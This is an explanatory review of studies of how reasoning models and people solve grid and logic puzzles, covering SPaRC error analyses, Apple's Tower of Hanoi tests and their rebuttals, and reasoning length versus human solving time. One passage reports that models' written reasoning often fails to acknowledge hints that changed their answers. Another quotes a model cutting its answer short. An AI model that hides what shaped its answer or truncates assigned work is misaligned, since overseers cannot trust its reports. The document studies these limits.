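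In *Understanding how players solve puzzles*, Lofaro, Hoffmann and colleagues studied Binairo, a puzzle in which the player fills a grid with two symbols under rules about their arrangement. Players who used hints generally completed more puzzles than those who did not, so some players failed to finish puzzles that others could. The hints may not fully explain this difference, because players who asked for them may also have differed in other ways, such as patience.

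*Longitudinal, self-directed gameplay as a window into the development of expertise* (2026) introduces a public website that may provide better evidence. The site offers Sudoku, Minesweeper and other logic puzzles, and its designers propose to study people who play by choice over long periods. They argue that most studies of human problem-solving rely on brief laboratory tasks and coarse measures of behaviour.

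Written logic questions provide clearer cases of human failure. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models*, assembled LogiEval, a collection of 6,235 questions from examinations such as the American law school admission test and the Chinese civil service examination. The examination records include the share of people who answered a question correctly. Liu and colleagues tested seven reasoning models, including o4-mini, and compared them with people at five levels of human accuracy:

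| People who answered correctly | Models that answered correctly |
|---|---|
| 18% | 6 of 7 |
| 31% | 0 of 7 |
| 41% | 7 of 7 |
| 63% | 0 of 7 |
| 85% | 7 of 7 |

Liu and colleagues give the model results as percentages with a sample size of seven, which is also the number of models, so each row probably describes a single question. Five questions are far too few to support the paper's broader claim that models excel at the extremes of difficulty. They do show that most people can get a question wrong that nearly all the models get right, or the reverse. Over larger groups of questions, people and models often had similar scores. On questions about analysing an argument, for example, people averaged 85.2% and the seven models scored between 81.2% and 89.9%.

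LogiEval's results rule out the general claim that people stay accurate on hard reasoning problems while models collapse. However, its questions are verbal and multiple-choice, so they do not measure how people would do on larger grids. SPaRC's range of difficulty was well within people's ability but not models'. A set of puzzles chosen to be hard for people could give a different result.

The trend in solving times gives a rough idea of where people might begin to fail on SPaRC puzzles. The mean time more than doubled from level 3 to level 4, and again from level 4 to level 5. Two more increases of that size would take it past 10 minutes, when the six solvers were allowed to give up. SPaRC stops at level 5, but grids of 8 by 8 or 10 by 10 squares would be easy to define, and practised, patient solvers could probably manage some of them. The Göttingen results are evidence of high human accuracy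 only on grids of up to 6 by 6 squares, for solvers who understand the rules well and can draw and redraw the line.

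## Where do the models' answers go wrong?

On the 500 test puzzles, o4-mini gave 421 wrong answers. In 296 of them the line was not a valid path, so it would have failed even on a grid without symbols. In the other 125 the path was valid but broke at least one of the symbols' rules.

### Invalid paths

The checker that Kaesberg and colleagues released compares an answer with the puzzle's known solutions and tests it for four kinds of path error. The 2 by 2 stars puzzle, which starts at (0,1) and ends at (2,4), can illustrate each of them:

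- Incorrect start or end: the list begins or finishes in the wrong place, for example at (0,2) instead of (0,1).
- Disconnected line: the list jumps between positions that are not neighbours. A line that goes from (0,2) straight to (0,4) leaves out (0,3).
- Intersecting line: the line visits a position twice, as it would if it circled the top-left square and came back to the start.
- Rule cell crossing: the line enters a square instead of staying on the sides. One step right from the start leads to (1,1), where there is a star.

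The table shows the percentage of each model's 500 answers that contained each error. Gaps belong to the symbols' rules, so crossing one is not a path error. The last column is the percentage left after subtracting invalid paths and solved puzzles.

| Model | Start or end | Disconnected | Intersecting | Rule cell crossing | Any path error | Valid path, broken rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 3.8% | 27.6% | 31.2% | 51.2% | 59.2% | 25.0% |
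| o3-mini | 3.0% | 13.2% | 8.0% | 56.2% | 63.2% | 28.6% |
| QwQ 32B | 1.6% | 26.2% | 30.8% | 70.0% | 76.4% | 17.8% |
| R1 70B | 10.2% | 52.4% | 35.8% | 57.6% | 82.2% | 13.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.8% | 87.0% | 51.0% | 55.0% | 93.6% | 4.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 40.8% | 37.6% | 42.0% | 84.6% | 88.0% | 10.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8.0% | 41.0% | 20.2% | 59.0% | 90.6% | 9.0% |

On average, o4-mini's invalid paths each contained nearly two kinds of error, and 86% of these paths entered a square. The prompt told every model that the line can never occupy a position with two odd coordinates, which is the inside of a square. In text, however, the inside of a square looks much like a side because each is a single entry in a table. About a fifth of the entries are insides of squares.

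GPT-4.1 made more basic errors. It gave a disconnected line in 87% of its answers and a wrong start or end in more than half. Some of the lines may have counted as disconnected only because of how the model wrote them down. If a model lists only the corners where its line turns, the route is clear, but the checker counts the missing positions as breaks. The prompt's worked example may encourage this mistake, because its explanation moves from corner to corner before it lists every position. Kaesberg and colleagues also acknowledge that their program can misread an answer with words between the coordinates, though they say such cases are rare.

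The two best models, o4-mini and o3-mini, differed mainly in how often their valid paths obeyed the rules. Solutions made up 39% of o4-mini's valid paths, compared with 22% of o3-mini's. o4-mini solved 38 more puzzles than o3-mini but wrote only 20 more valid paths, so path errors explain little of the difference between them.

o4-mini could usually write a valid path when a puzzle contained only gaps, so many of its invalid paths may have causes other than misreading the grid. On puzzles with other symbols, a model that finds no solution still has to answer, and it may submit an attempt it has already found to be faulty. OpenAI does not release o4-mini's full reasoning, so Kaesberg and colleagues couldn't check how often this happened.

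Newer models write fewer invalid paths. Kaesberg and colleagues (April 2026) report that the stronger open models rarely wrote them when giving the whole solution at once, but publish no rates. GPT-OSS 120B still failed on 78% of the puzzles, so most of its failures must have been valid paths that broke a rule. Formatting errors caused more than half of the weaker models' failures. Rewording the prompt reduces path errors, and Spatial-Gym, the step-by-step version of the test, prevents them by offering only legal moves.

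### Valid paths that break a rule

To find out why valid paths failed, Kaesberg and colleagues read the written reasoning of R1 70B, which is openly available. They used puzzles with only one kind of rule and selected the answers in which the path was valid but the rule was not satisfied. There were 48 of these:

| Found in the reasoning | Answers |
|---|---|
| Logical fallacy | 36 |
| Misreading of the grid or its coordinates | 26 |
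| Several steps at once, without checking each | 23 |
| A mistake or dead end that the model noticed | 25 |

The categories overlap. The counts for the three kinds of error add up to 85, or nearly two per answer, and at least 14 answers must have combined a logical fallacy with a misreading of the grid. The boundaries between categories are also loose, since the paper gives examples of each but doesn't define them. With only 48 answers, the difference between 26 and 23 is too small to be meaningful.

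The sample covers a small part of one model's failures. R1 70B failed on 274 of the 300 test puzzles that have a single kind of rule. If the 48 answers came from those puzzles, they make up about 18% of its failures there, and the rest were invalid paths. R1 70B was trained to imitate another model's reasoning, so it may reason differently from o4-mini. The percentages may therefore not apply to other models, but individual cases show how a wrong answer can arise.

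### A solution with x and y swapped

One of the failures is a 2 by 2 puzzle with four dots. The positions in R1 70B's reasoning imply the following grid, in which N marks an empty square:

```
['+', '+', 'E', '+', '+']
['+', 'N', '.', 'N', '+']
['S', '+', '+', '+', '.']
['+', 'N', '+', 'N', '+']
['.', '+', '+', '+', '.']
```

The start is at (0,2) and the end is at (2,0). In the prompt's coordinates, which give the column first, the dots are at (2,1), (4,2), (0,4) and (4,4). R1 70B first confused the number of squares with the number of positions, then corrected itself. It also considered and rejected a step into a square.

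The model then listed the dots as (1,2), (2,4), (4,0) and (4,4), with the row first, and built a line through all four: (0,2), (1,2), (2,2), (2,3), (2,4), (3,4), (4,4), (4,3), (4,2), (4,1), (4,0), (3,0), (2,0). Its directions did not consistently treat the first number as either the row or the column. It described the step from (1,2) to (2,2) as going down and the step from (2,4) to (3,4) as going right, although both increase the first number.

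Before answering, R1 70B checked its list of dots and confirmed that the line visited each one. On the real grid, the line runs to the centre, down to the bottom edge, right to the corner, up the right side and back along the top to the end. It passes through the dots at (4,4) and (4,2) but misses the other two.

Swapping x and y in every position turns the line into a correct solution that runs from the end to the start. R1 70B had therefore solved the puzzle but written down the mirror image of its solution. Its final check used the same swapped coordinates, so it could not catch the error.

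The mirrored line counted as a valid path only because this puzzle's start and end are mirror images of each other. In most puzzles, a complete swap would put the start or end in the wrong place, an error o4-mini made in only 3.8% of its answers. A complete swap also can't move a line into a square, because two odd coordinates are still odd when swapped. Swapped axes are therefore an unlikely cause of the most common path error, unless a model switches between the two systems partway through a line.

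Models do sometimes switch between putting the row first and putting the column first, but this doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. When GPT-OSS 120B solved the 2 by 2 stars puzzle one move at a time, it put the column first at one step and the row first at the next. This did no harm because it only had to choose a direction. *Grid Spatial Understanding* (2026) also describes models that lost track of the two axes when they had to follow directions from a traveller's point of view.

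### A search that stopped too early

Another of R1 70B's failures is a stars puzzle that closely resembles the one GPT-OSS solved. The main difference is that stars of the same colour are diagonally opposite each other:

```
['+', 'S', '+', '+', '+']
['+', '*-B', '+', '*-R', '+']
['+', '+', '+', '+', '+']
['+', '*-R', '+', '*-B', '+']
['+', 'E', '+', '+', '+']
```

The easiest solution goes left from the start and follows the border down to the end: (1,0), (0,0), (0,1), (0,2), (0,3), (0,4), (1,4). All four stars stay in one region, where each has exactly one partner of its own colour. Of the puzzle's eleven valid paths, only one other is a solution, and it follows the border in the opposite direction. Any path through the middle separates at least one pair.

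R1 70B first considered a straight line down from the start, which would have passed through two squares. It then tried to find a line that would put the blue stars in one region and the red stars in another. The rules do not require this, and the diagonal arrangement makes it impossible, but R1 70B kept searching for a loop around the blue stars.

One attempt by R1 70B began (1,0), (0,0), (0,1), (0,2), as the border solution does. Two more steps down and one to the right would have finished the puzzle. Instead, the line turned right to the centre, went down to the bottom edge and came back left to the end, which cut off the bottom-left square and isolated a red star. The model detected that this line did not enclose the blue stars, wrote that it was stuck and submitted its latest attempt.

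It had read the coordinates correctly. What it lacked was the idea that both colours could share a region. GPT-OSS 120B considered this possibility before its first move and concluded that every star would still have a partner, although its puzzle had twice as many solutions. (R1 70B is not alone in giving up: *TopoBench* (2026) found frequent surrender in model reasoning on other grid puzzles.)

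So the 25 answers in which R1 70B flagged a problem don't show that it was close to a solution. In this puzzle, it correctly identified something its line didn't do, but the puzzle didn't require the line to do that.

### Does the written reasoning explain the answer?

A model's wrong answer does not always come from the mistake in its written reasoning. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models to find paths through mazes of 30 by 30 cells. The training examples included the steps of a standard search program, so a computer could check whether the models' own written steps were valid. The models often found a correct path after writing invalid steps. Other models, trained on steps taken from the wrong mazes, performed about as well, and better on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

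Larger models' written reasoning can also leave out what influenced their answers. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave twelve open reasoning models multiple-choice questions with hints added. When a hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. In an earlier test that Young cites, the rate was 39% for DeepSeek-R1, the model whose reasoning R1 70B was trained to imitate.

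These findings cast more doubt on the counts from the 48 answers than on the two cases above. Valmeekam and colleagues tested tiny models that wrote in a formal notation, and Young tested whether models admit to using a hint, not whether they describe a grid correctly. In the dots puzzle, the model submitted the line its reasoning had built, and swapping that line's coordinates gives an exact solution, which is hard to explain as a coincidence. A label such as "logical fallacy" is less certain, because a model might write a bad argument for a line it would have chosen anyway.

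### Accuracy by rule

The table gives results for all ten smaller test sets. Its third column shows the score o4-mini would have had if its accuracy depended only on difficulty level.

| Rules in the set | o4-mini | Expected from levels | o3-mini | QwQ 32B | R1 70B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps | 84% | 36% | 48% | 52% | 32% | 6% |
| Stars | 34% | 15% | 8% | 28% | 2% | 2% |
| Dots | 22% | 33% | 10% | 6% | 4% | 0% |
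| Stones | 16% | 5% | 6% | 8% | 2% | 0% |
| Polyominoes | 16% | 14% | 2% | 20% | 8% | 14% |
| Triangles | 14% | 22% | 4% | 2% | 4% | 0% |
| Stones, stars | 20% | 8% | 6% | 8% | 6% | 2% |
| Gaps, dots, triangles | 18% | 27% | 8% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Dots, stars, polyominoes | 8% | 12% | 10% | 6% | 2% | 0% |
| Polyominoes, subtracted shapes | 4% | 7% | 2% | 2% | 0% | 2% |

Gaps are clearly the easiest rule for o4-mini. It also did better than expected on stars and stones, by a margin that chance would not easily explain. The shortfalls on dots and triangles could be due to chance, since o4-mini solved 11 of the 50 dots puzzles, which gives a 95% interval of 13% to 35%.

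o4-mini's 4% score on puzzles with subtracted shapes is weak evidence that this rule is especially hard for models. Of the 50 puzzles, 34 are at difficulty levels 4 and 5, where o4-mini solved almost nothing under any rules. It solved two of the 50, close to the three or four expected from their levels.

The newest figures by rule, from April 2026, cover puzzles that mix several rules. GPT-OSS 120B solved about 21% of the test puzzles with gaps and 22% of those with dots, so gaps no longer stand out when other rules also apply. It solved 10% of the puzzles with stars, 10% of those with polyominoes and one of the 25 with subtracted shapes.

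### Why are gaps easier than dots?

Kaesberg and colleagues' explanation is that a mistake with a gap becomes apparent sooner than a mistake with a dot. This explanation depends on how well a model checks its own steps, because a model that answers in one reply gets no outside feedback.

R1 70B's reasoning fits this account poorly. On dots puzzles, it typically detected a missed dot while building the line but failed to find a route that included that dot. Its main difficulty on these puzzles was therefore repairing the line. On gaps puzzles, it often wrote several moves at once and crossed a gap without detecting the error, so the immediate feedback from gaps helped only when it checked each move.

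Stars and stones are also a problem for the feedback explanation. A solver can't fully check either rule until the line has closed off a region, so if the explanation were right, both should be at least as hard as dots. But o4-mini solved a larger share of the stars puzzles than of the dots puzzles, even though 29 dots puzzles were at level 1 and no stars puzzles were. It did worse on stones than on dots, but the stones set has 32 puzzles at levels 4 and 5, compared with 5 in the dots set.

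Results from Spatial-Gym offer only weak support. Its list of legal moves keeps the line out of gaps, but a model can still miss a dot. Across the eight models in the April paper, switching to single steps raised average accuracy from 7.1% to 7.8% on puzzles with gaps and lowered it from 7.7% to 6.6% on puzzles with dots. These changes amount to two or three puzzles per model, and most of the puzzles also include other rules.

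A simpler explanation is that dots require more planning. A puzzle with only gaps is a maze, and any route to the end that avoids the gaps solves it, including the shortest. Dots can force long detours, and a detour to one dot can block the way to another. In R1 70B's dots puzzle, the solution occupies 13 positions, while the shortest line from start to end occupies five. This explanation also fits R1 70B's tendency to identify a missed dot but fail to repair the line.

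### The route along the edge

Some weaker models did surprisingly well on polyominoes. QwQ 32B solved 20% of the 50 puzzles, more than o4-mini, and Gemma 3 solved 7, after solving only 6 of 500 in the main test. Kaesberg and colleagues attribute this to puzzles in which the shapes fill the whole grid, since a model can solve these by following the outer edge without working out how the shapes fit together. They suggest that weaker models fall back on such simple lines more often when a puzzle has many complicated shapes.

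The shortcut also works for some stars puzzles, although Kaesberg and colleagues attribute it only to the polyomino set. If a puzzle contains only stars and each colour appears exactly twice, a line along the border always solves it. This may partly explain why o4-mini and QwQ 32B did well on stars, although o3-mini and R1 70B, which scored 8% and 2%, evidently made little use of it. Kaesberg and colleagues do not report how many correct answers followed the border, so the scores for both rules may overstate how well the models can apply them.

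## Do models reason longer on harder puzzles, and does it help?

People spent about twelve times as long on a level 5 puzzle as on a level 1 puzzle. Kaesberg and colleagues report that reasoning models wrote only about 5% more tokens, and they conclude that models fail to match their effort to a puzzle's difficulty. But the 5% combines two models, one that wrote more tokens on the harder puzzles and one that wrote fewer.

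### Token counts on SPaRC

Kaesberg and colleagues give average token counts by level for four open models. The first two below are reasoning models, and the other two are instruction-tuned.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Change, level 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 14,433 | 14,201 | 13,983 | 14,073 | 13,114 | −9% |
| R1 70B | 7,647 | 9,120 | 9,375 | 10,134 | 9,990 | +31% |
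| Qwen 2.5 72B | 791 | 889 | 953 | 1,038 | 1,161 | +47% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 803 | 875 | 910 | 941 | 1,033 | +29% |

The counts for QwQ and R1 70B add up to 22,080 at level 1 and 23,104 at level 5, an increase of 4.6%. The published figure probably comes from this combined increase, which doesn't describe either model. The only figure for o4-mini is a total of about 59 million tokens over 6,500 puzzles, or roughly 9,100 per puzzle, with no breakdown by level. The claim about effort is therefore based on two models that rarely solved a puzzle.

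Kaesberg and colleagues contrast the 5% with an increase of about 40% for the instruction-tuned models. That increase is only 230 to 370 tokens, and much of it could come from the longer list of coordinates that a larger grid needs. It is therefore weak evidence that these models reasoned more on hard puzzles.

Even R1 70B's 31% increase is much smaller than the twelvefold increase in human solving times. One reason is that the reasoning models already wrote a lot on easy puzzles, which people solved in seconds.

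A limit on output could also produce a flat count. If the software stopped every answer at 16,000 tokens, for example, the average could not rise above that. Kaesberg and colleagues do not mention a limit for the open models, but their error counts allow a rough check. Models write their line last, so an answer that hits a limit usually contains no line. Of QwQ's 500 answers, 23.6% were valid paths and another 70.0% entered a square, so at least 93.6% contained a line, assuming the checker counts a missing line as an invalid path.

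On that assumption, a limit cut off at most 32 answers. If all 32 were at level 5, they would make up more than a third of the answers there, so the limit could have held down that level's average. But a fixed limit can only stop an average from rising, so it cannot explain why QwQ's average fell by 959 tokens between levels 4 and 5.

### Eight attempts instead of one

Models can also use more computation by attempting a puzzle several times. Kaesberg and colleagues gave models up to eight independent attempts at each puzzle and counted it as solved if at least one was correct, a measure called pass@8. The extra attempts raised o4-mini's score from 15.8% to 35.0%, but the gain was 32.5 percentage points at level 1 and only 2.3 at levels 4 and 5.

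If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in eight is

1 − (1 − p)⁸

With p at 15.8% for every puzzle, the formula gives 75%. The actual score was 40 points lower. Part of the shortfall is because some levels are much harder than others, and extra attempts help little on puzzles where p is close to zero. The last column below allows for this by applying the formula to each level separately. The numbers in brackets are puzzles solved, calculated from the published percentages and gains.

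| Levels | One attempt | Eight attempts | Expected if puzzles within a level were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.7% (41) | 80.2% (69) | 99% |
| 2 and 3 | 15.1% (36) | 41.8% (100) | 71% |
| 4 and 5 | 1.1% (2) | 3.4% (6) | 9% |
| All | 15.8% (79) | 35.0% (175) | 54% |

Differences between levels explain about 21 of the 40 missing points. The other 19 must come from differences between puzzles of the same level, some of which o4-mini failed repeatedly. If all 86 level 1 puzzles had been equally hard, o4-mini would have left fewer than one unsolved after eight attempts, but it left 17.

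The overall scores are consistent with o4-mini having a 45% chance of solving each of about 35% of the puzzles and no chance of solving the rest. The real division is surely less sharp, but most of o4-mini's failures cannot be random slips that a second attempt would usually avoid. Either it made similar mistakes each time, or the search was too long to finish in a single attempt.

Pass@8 is an upper bound on what o4-mini could achieve with eight attempts, because something still has to pick out the correct answer, though a checker could do this for SPaRC. Pass@8 also doesn't test longer reasoning, because each attempt starts from scratch, whereas a person who spends two minutes on a puzzle can learn from the lines that failed.

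### Apple's puzzles of adjustable size

In June 2025, a month after SPaRC appeared, researchers at Apple reported that models not only fail on hard puzzles but also reason less about them. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that they could make harder by adding pieces:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a resting place. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
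- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers stand in a line with one empty space between the colours and must swap sides. A checker can slide forward into the space or jump over one checker of the other colour. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
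- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a target arrangement, moving only the top block of a stack.

Shojaee and colleagues compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on and off, and compared DeepSeek's R1 with V3, a similar model that does not reason at length. They also tested o3-mini and a smaller model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens.

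On small puzzles, the models without long reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large puzzles, accuracy fell to zero for both kinds, though the reasoning models could solve larger puzzles before this happened.

Reasoning effort at first increased with puzzle size. It began to fall near the size at which accuracy collapsed, although most answers were still far below the token limit. The fall was steepest for o3-mini and mildest for Claude.

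Claude's written reasoning contained candidate solutions, which the simulator could also check. On easy puzzles, Claude often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. On medium puzzles, the correct solution usually came late, after several wrong ones. On puzzles beyond the point of collapse, Claude's reasoning contained no correct solutions, and it often stayed with an early mistake.

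Shojaee and colleagues also tested models with a solution method in the prompt. Following a method should take much less work than discovering one, but accuracy on Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes as before. They took this as evidence that models have trouble carrying out logical steps as well as finding a strategy.

The method for Tower of Hanoi determines every move, so the Hanoi result tests only whether a model can carry out the steps. The method for Checker Jumping tries each possible move in turn and backtracks from dead ends, so a model that follows it still has to search as well.

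### The replies

Within days, Lawsen (2025) argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, that the collapse came from the design of the tests. Lawsen was plainly right that the models had lost credit for failing to solve some River Crossing puzzles that had no solution. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases from a revised version of their paper, but replied that accuracy had mostly collapsed by three pairs, which can cross in 11 moves.

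Lawsen's objection about length is weaker, because the collapse began at seven or eight disks, well before a full Tower of Hanoi solution would reach the 64,000-token limit. The eight-disk solution takes 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens at ten tokens per move. At that rate, solutions for up to 12 disks fit within the limit, and Shojaee and colleagues later dropped the larger puzzles. Lawsen acknowledged the early collapse and suggested that models were choosing to cut their answers short. In one output, for example, a model wrote that it was stopping to avoid making the answer too long.

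Cutting a list of moves short does not explain the wrong moves, because the moves a model does write can all be correct. Shojaee and colleagues found that the first error in an eight-disk solution typically came at around move 40 or 50.

Lawsen also asked four models, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to write a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. They did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for reliable statistics. The program is a standard exercise, so the models may have reproduced it from their training data. If they already knew the method, it is less surprising that supplying it in the prompt didn't help, because they lacked the ability to apply it by hand hundreds of times without a mistake.

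Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) retested both disputed puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. To remove the problem of length, they asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time and began each request from the position the model had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from four disks onward. They often made legal moves back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

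The results on River Crossing were very different. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable puzzles, Gemini solved them with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four. These puzzles are easier than their size suggests, because two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back, repeatedly. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. Gemini also had little difficulty with two or three pairs and a boat for two, the sizes at which Shojaee and colleagues had seen other models fail, so the early collapse on River Crossing was a weakness of particular models.

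The replication also found a decline in effort. When Gemini received the Hanoi puzzle in short stages, it used more tokens per request as the puzzle got harder, then fewer once it could no longer solve it. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues measured tokens per request because a run that ends at an early mistake has a low total token count, however much effort the model was making.

### Small errors over many moves

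Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether random token choices caused the collapse. A model normally picks each token partly at random, so a long answer has many chances for a bad pick that can ruin the solution. They ran R1 at temperature zero, which makes it always pick the most likely token, and its accuracy collapsed at eight disks. With the usual randomness, it did slightly better, solving 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsing at nine.

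Even without this randomness, a model can make small errors by miscalculating a step. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) describes a test in which models listed the first moves of a ten-disk Hanoi puzzle, with the disks relabelled at random so that a memorized answer would not work. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves grew, matching a curve that a steady build-up of small errors would produce. The paper concludes that the collapse is not a failure of reasoning.

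This build-up of errors explains the effect of asking for more moves in the same puzzle, but a constant error rate per move can't fully explain Apple's results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. If "nearly perfect" means 95%, the same error rate per move would give 66% accuracy with eight disks. Its actual accuracy was close to zero, so its error rate per move must have risen with the number of disks.

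SPaRC avoids the two main objections to Apple's tests. Every puzzle has a solution, and the longest possible line on the largest grid has fewer than 100 positions. SPaRC also requires the solver to search for a line that satisfies all the rules, whereas someone who knows the method for Hanoi can solve it without searching. The collapse in Apple's tests is therefore only loosely comparable to the one on SPaRC. Shojaee and colleagues also did not test people, many of whom would presumably make a mistake somewhere in 255 written moves too.

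### Tokens and human solving times

On other kinds of problem, models write more where people take longer. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2025) compared the length of models' reasoning with people's response times, and its journal version covers seven types of problem. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, arithmetic took the least effort for both people and models, and ARC took the most. In ARC, the solver works out how one coloured grid turns into another and applies the same change to a new grid.

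In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026), the correlation between R1's token counts and human times was 0.97 across seven types of problem and averaged 0.57 among problems of the same type. Token counts therefore accounted for about a third of the variation in human times within a type. This within-type comparison is more similar to the SPaRC comparison, where all the puzzles are of one kind.

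The match is weaker on ARC, the type most like SPaRC. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed the same data for several reasoning models, including R1 and QwQ, and found correlations of only 0.16 to 0.30 on ARC. QwQ's flat count on SPaRC is therefore less surprising.

Wang also found that when several people tried the same ARC problem, those who solved it spent about 27% longer than those who did not. Some people evidently gave up early, since the fastest quarter of failed attempts had a median of 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 for the slowest quarter. For models, by contrast, reasoning was typically about 2.2 times as long in failed attempts as in successful ones, and failures remained longer when Wang compared attempts at the same problem. Failed attempts also contained more words such as "wait" and "actually", even after an adjustment for length.

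The pattern was similar for questions of intuitive judgment, but less clear for a set of questions about relations between things, where each model made only five to eight errors.

If failed attempts also run long on SPaRC, the averages by level are misleading. QwQ failed 79% of the level 1 puzzles and R1 70B failed 83%, so long failures would account for most of the tokens even on the easiest puzzles. Kaesberg and colleagues do not report tokens separately for right and wrong answers. If successful attempts at level 1 were half as long as failed ones, QwQ's failed attempts would have averaged about 16,100 tokens at level 1 and 13,100 at level 5, a decrease of 19%. R1 70B's would have increased by 19%, compared with 31% for all its attempts. On this assumption, QwQ looks more like the models in Apple's study, which reasoned less once puzzles became too hard for them to solve.

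### Does more reasoning improve the answer?

A correlation with human times doesn't show that the extra tokens help. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, tested whether they do by changing the length of GPT-OSS 120B's reasoning on six of the seven types of problem, including one condition with no reasoning. Accuracy barely changed on five of the six. The researchers suggest that models write more on hard problems because their training data paired such problems with longer examples.

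Hu and Wang repeated part of this test with GPT-OSS 120B and its smaller version, at low, medium and high effort. The effort setting had only a modest effect on how much the models wrote, and almost none on arithmetic, so they describe it as a ceiling on reasoning length. How the models divide their reasoning among problems seems to depend on training. At every setting, the models wrote more for problems that took people longer, and nearly always more for harder sums than for easier ones.

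This weakens the case that models are wordy regardless of difficulty. It doesn't show that the extra words help, and these problems are a poor test of that because models already solve many of them easily. Reasoning clearly helps on SPaRC, where Qwen 3 14B did far better with its reasoning turned on.

Hu and Wang also cite evidence that models trained to imitate another model's reasoning match human times much less closely. The average correlation fell from 0.64 for the original models to 0.34 for the imitators. R1 70B was trained this way, yet its token count rose with difficulty on SPaRC while QwQ's fell, so imitation training does not explain the flat average.

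Later studies had mixed results. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), published in September, covers problems that require finding the best explanation for some facts. Token counts again rose with the time people took, even after adjusting for text length, and the relationship was clear for GPT-OSS 120B. In October, *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) reported a test with 50 items based on invented words. o4-mini wrote more for items that took people longer, but the results across models did not support a general match between output length and human time.

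*The Reasoning Tax* (2026) examines what share of an answer's cost goes to reasoning. For GPT-5.5, a newer closed model, that share rose from 76.7% at the high effort setting to 85.5% at the next setting up on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The paper finds that higher settings often improve accuracy only slightly. But these questions depend heavily on knowledge, and extra reasoning may help more on puzzles where the solver has to search.

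## Does the way the puzzle is presented account for the failures?

Changing how the puzzles were presented moved most models' scores on SPaRC by a few percentage points and made almost no difference at level 5. By April 2026, the Göttingen group had rewritten the prompt, let models draw the line one move at a time, and replaced the text grid with a picture. No model solved more than 22% of the 500 puzzles in any of these tests.

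### Worked examples and wording

The standard prompt contains one solved puzzle. Kaesberg and colleagues also tested o4-mini with no solved puzzle, with two, and with a rewritten prompt that stresses the rules for a valid path:

| Prompt | Accuracy | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| No worked example | 12.6% | 63 |
| One worked example (standard) | 15.8% | 79 |
| Two worked examples | 14.8% | 74 |
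| Path rules stressed | 21.0% | 105 |

The first three scores are too close to rank. With 500 puzzles, scores in this range must differ by about four points before the difference is unlikely to be chance. The second example was of little use for most puzzles because it shows how to handle subtracted shapes, which are rare in the test set. Two examples gave better results than one at level 1 but worse results on harder puzzles. Neither the one-example nor the two-example prompt reduced path errors, and o4-mini made slightly fewer with no example.

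The rewritten prompt had a larger effect. In it, Kaesberg and colleagues wrote that the line goes around the squares and never through them, and they listed the path rules separately. The share of o4-mini's answers that entered a square fell from 51.2% to 29.0%, and the share in which the line met itself fell from 31.2% to 21.2%. Although 111 fewer answers entered a square, o4-mini solved only 26 more puzzles, so most of the answers that avoided this error evidently failed in some other way. At level 5, o4-mini still solved one puzzle out of 89.

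These scores may understate how much stressing the path rules helps, because the rewritten prompt also contains mistakes about other rules. It generally allows the solver to rotate polyominoes, which SPaRC forbids. It also allows a star to be paired only with another star or a stone, although the solved example in the standard prompt pairs a star with a polyomino. Polyominoes and stars are both common in the test set, so these mistakes could have made o4-mini fail some puzzles it would otherwise have solved.

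### One move at a time

A model that must write out its whole line in one reply can fail because it writes the line down badly, even if it has understood the rules. Spatial-Gym removes this source of failure. Kaesberg and colleagues designed it as a Markov decision process, a standard description of step-by-step choices in which the next situation depends only on the present one and the chosen move. It has these parts:

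- **State:** the grid with its symbols, the line so far, the current position and the legal moves.
- **Moves:** up, down, left and right. The program offers only moves to unvisited positions that the line may occupy.
- **Ending:** a run ends when the line reaches the end point, when no legal move remains, or after 100 steps. Only 3.9% of runs reached the limit, mostly because a model kept undoing and redoing moves.
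- **Rewards:** a solved puzzle earns +1 and any other ending −1. Each step also earns +0.01 if the line so far matches the beginning of a known solution, and −0.01 if it does not.

The rewards are for training and did not appear in the messages to the tested models, so a model received no warning when its line could no longer be extended to a solution.

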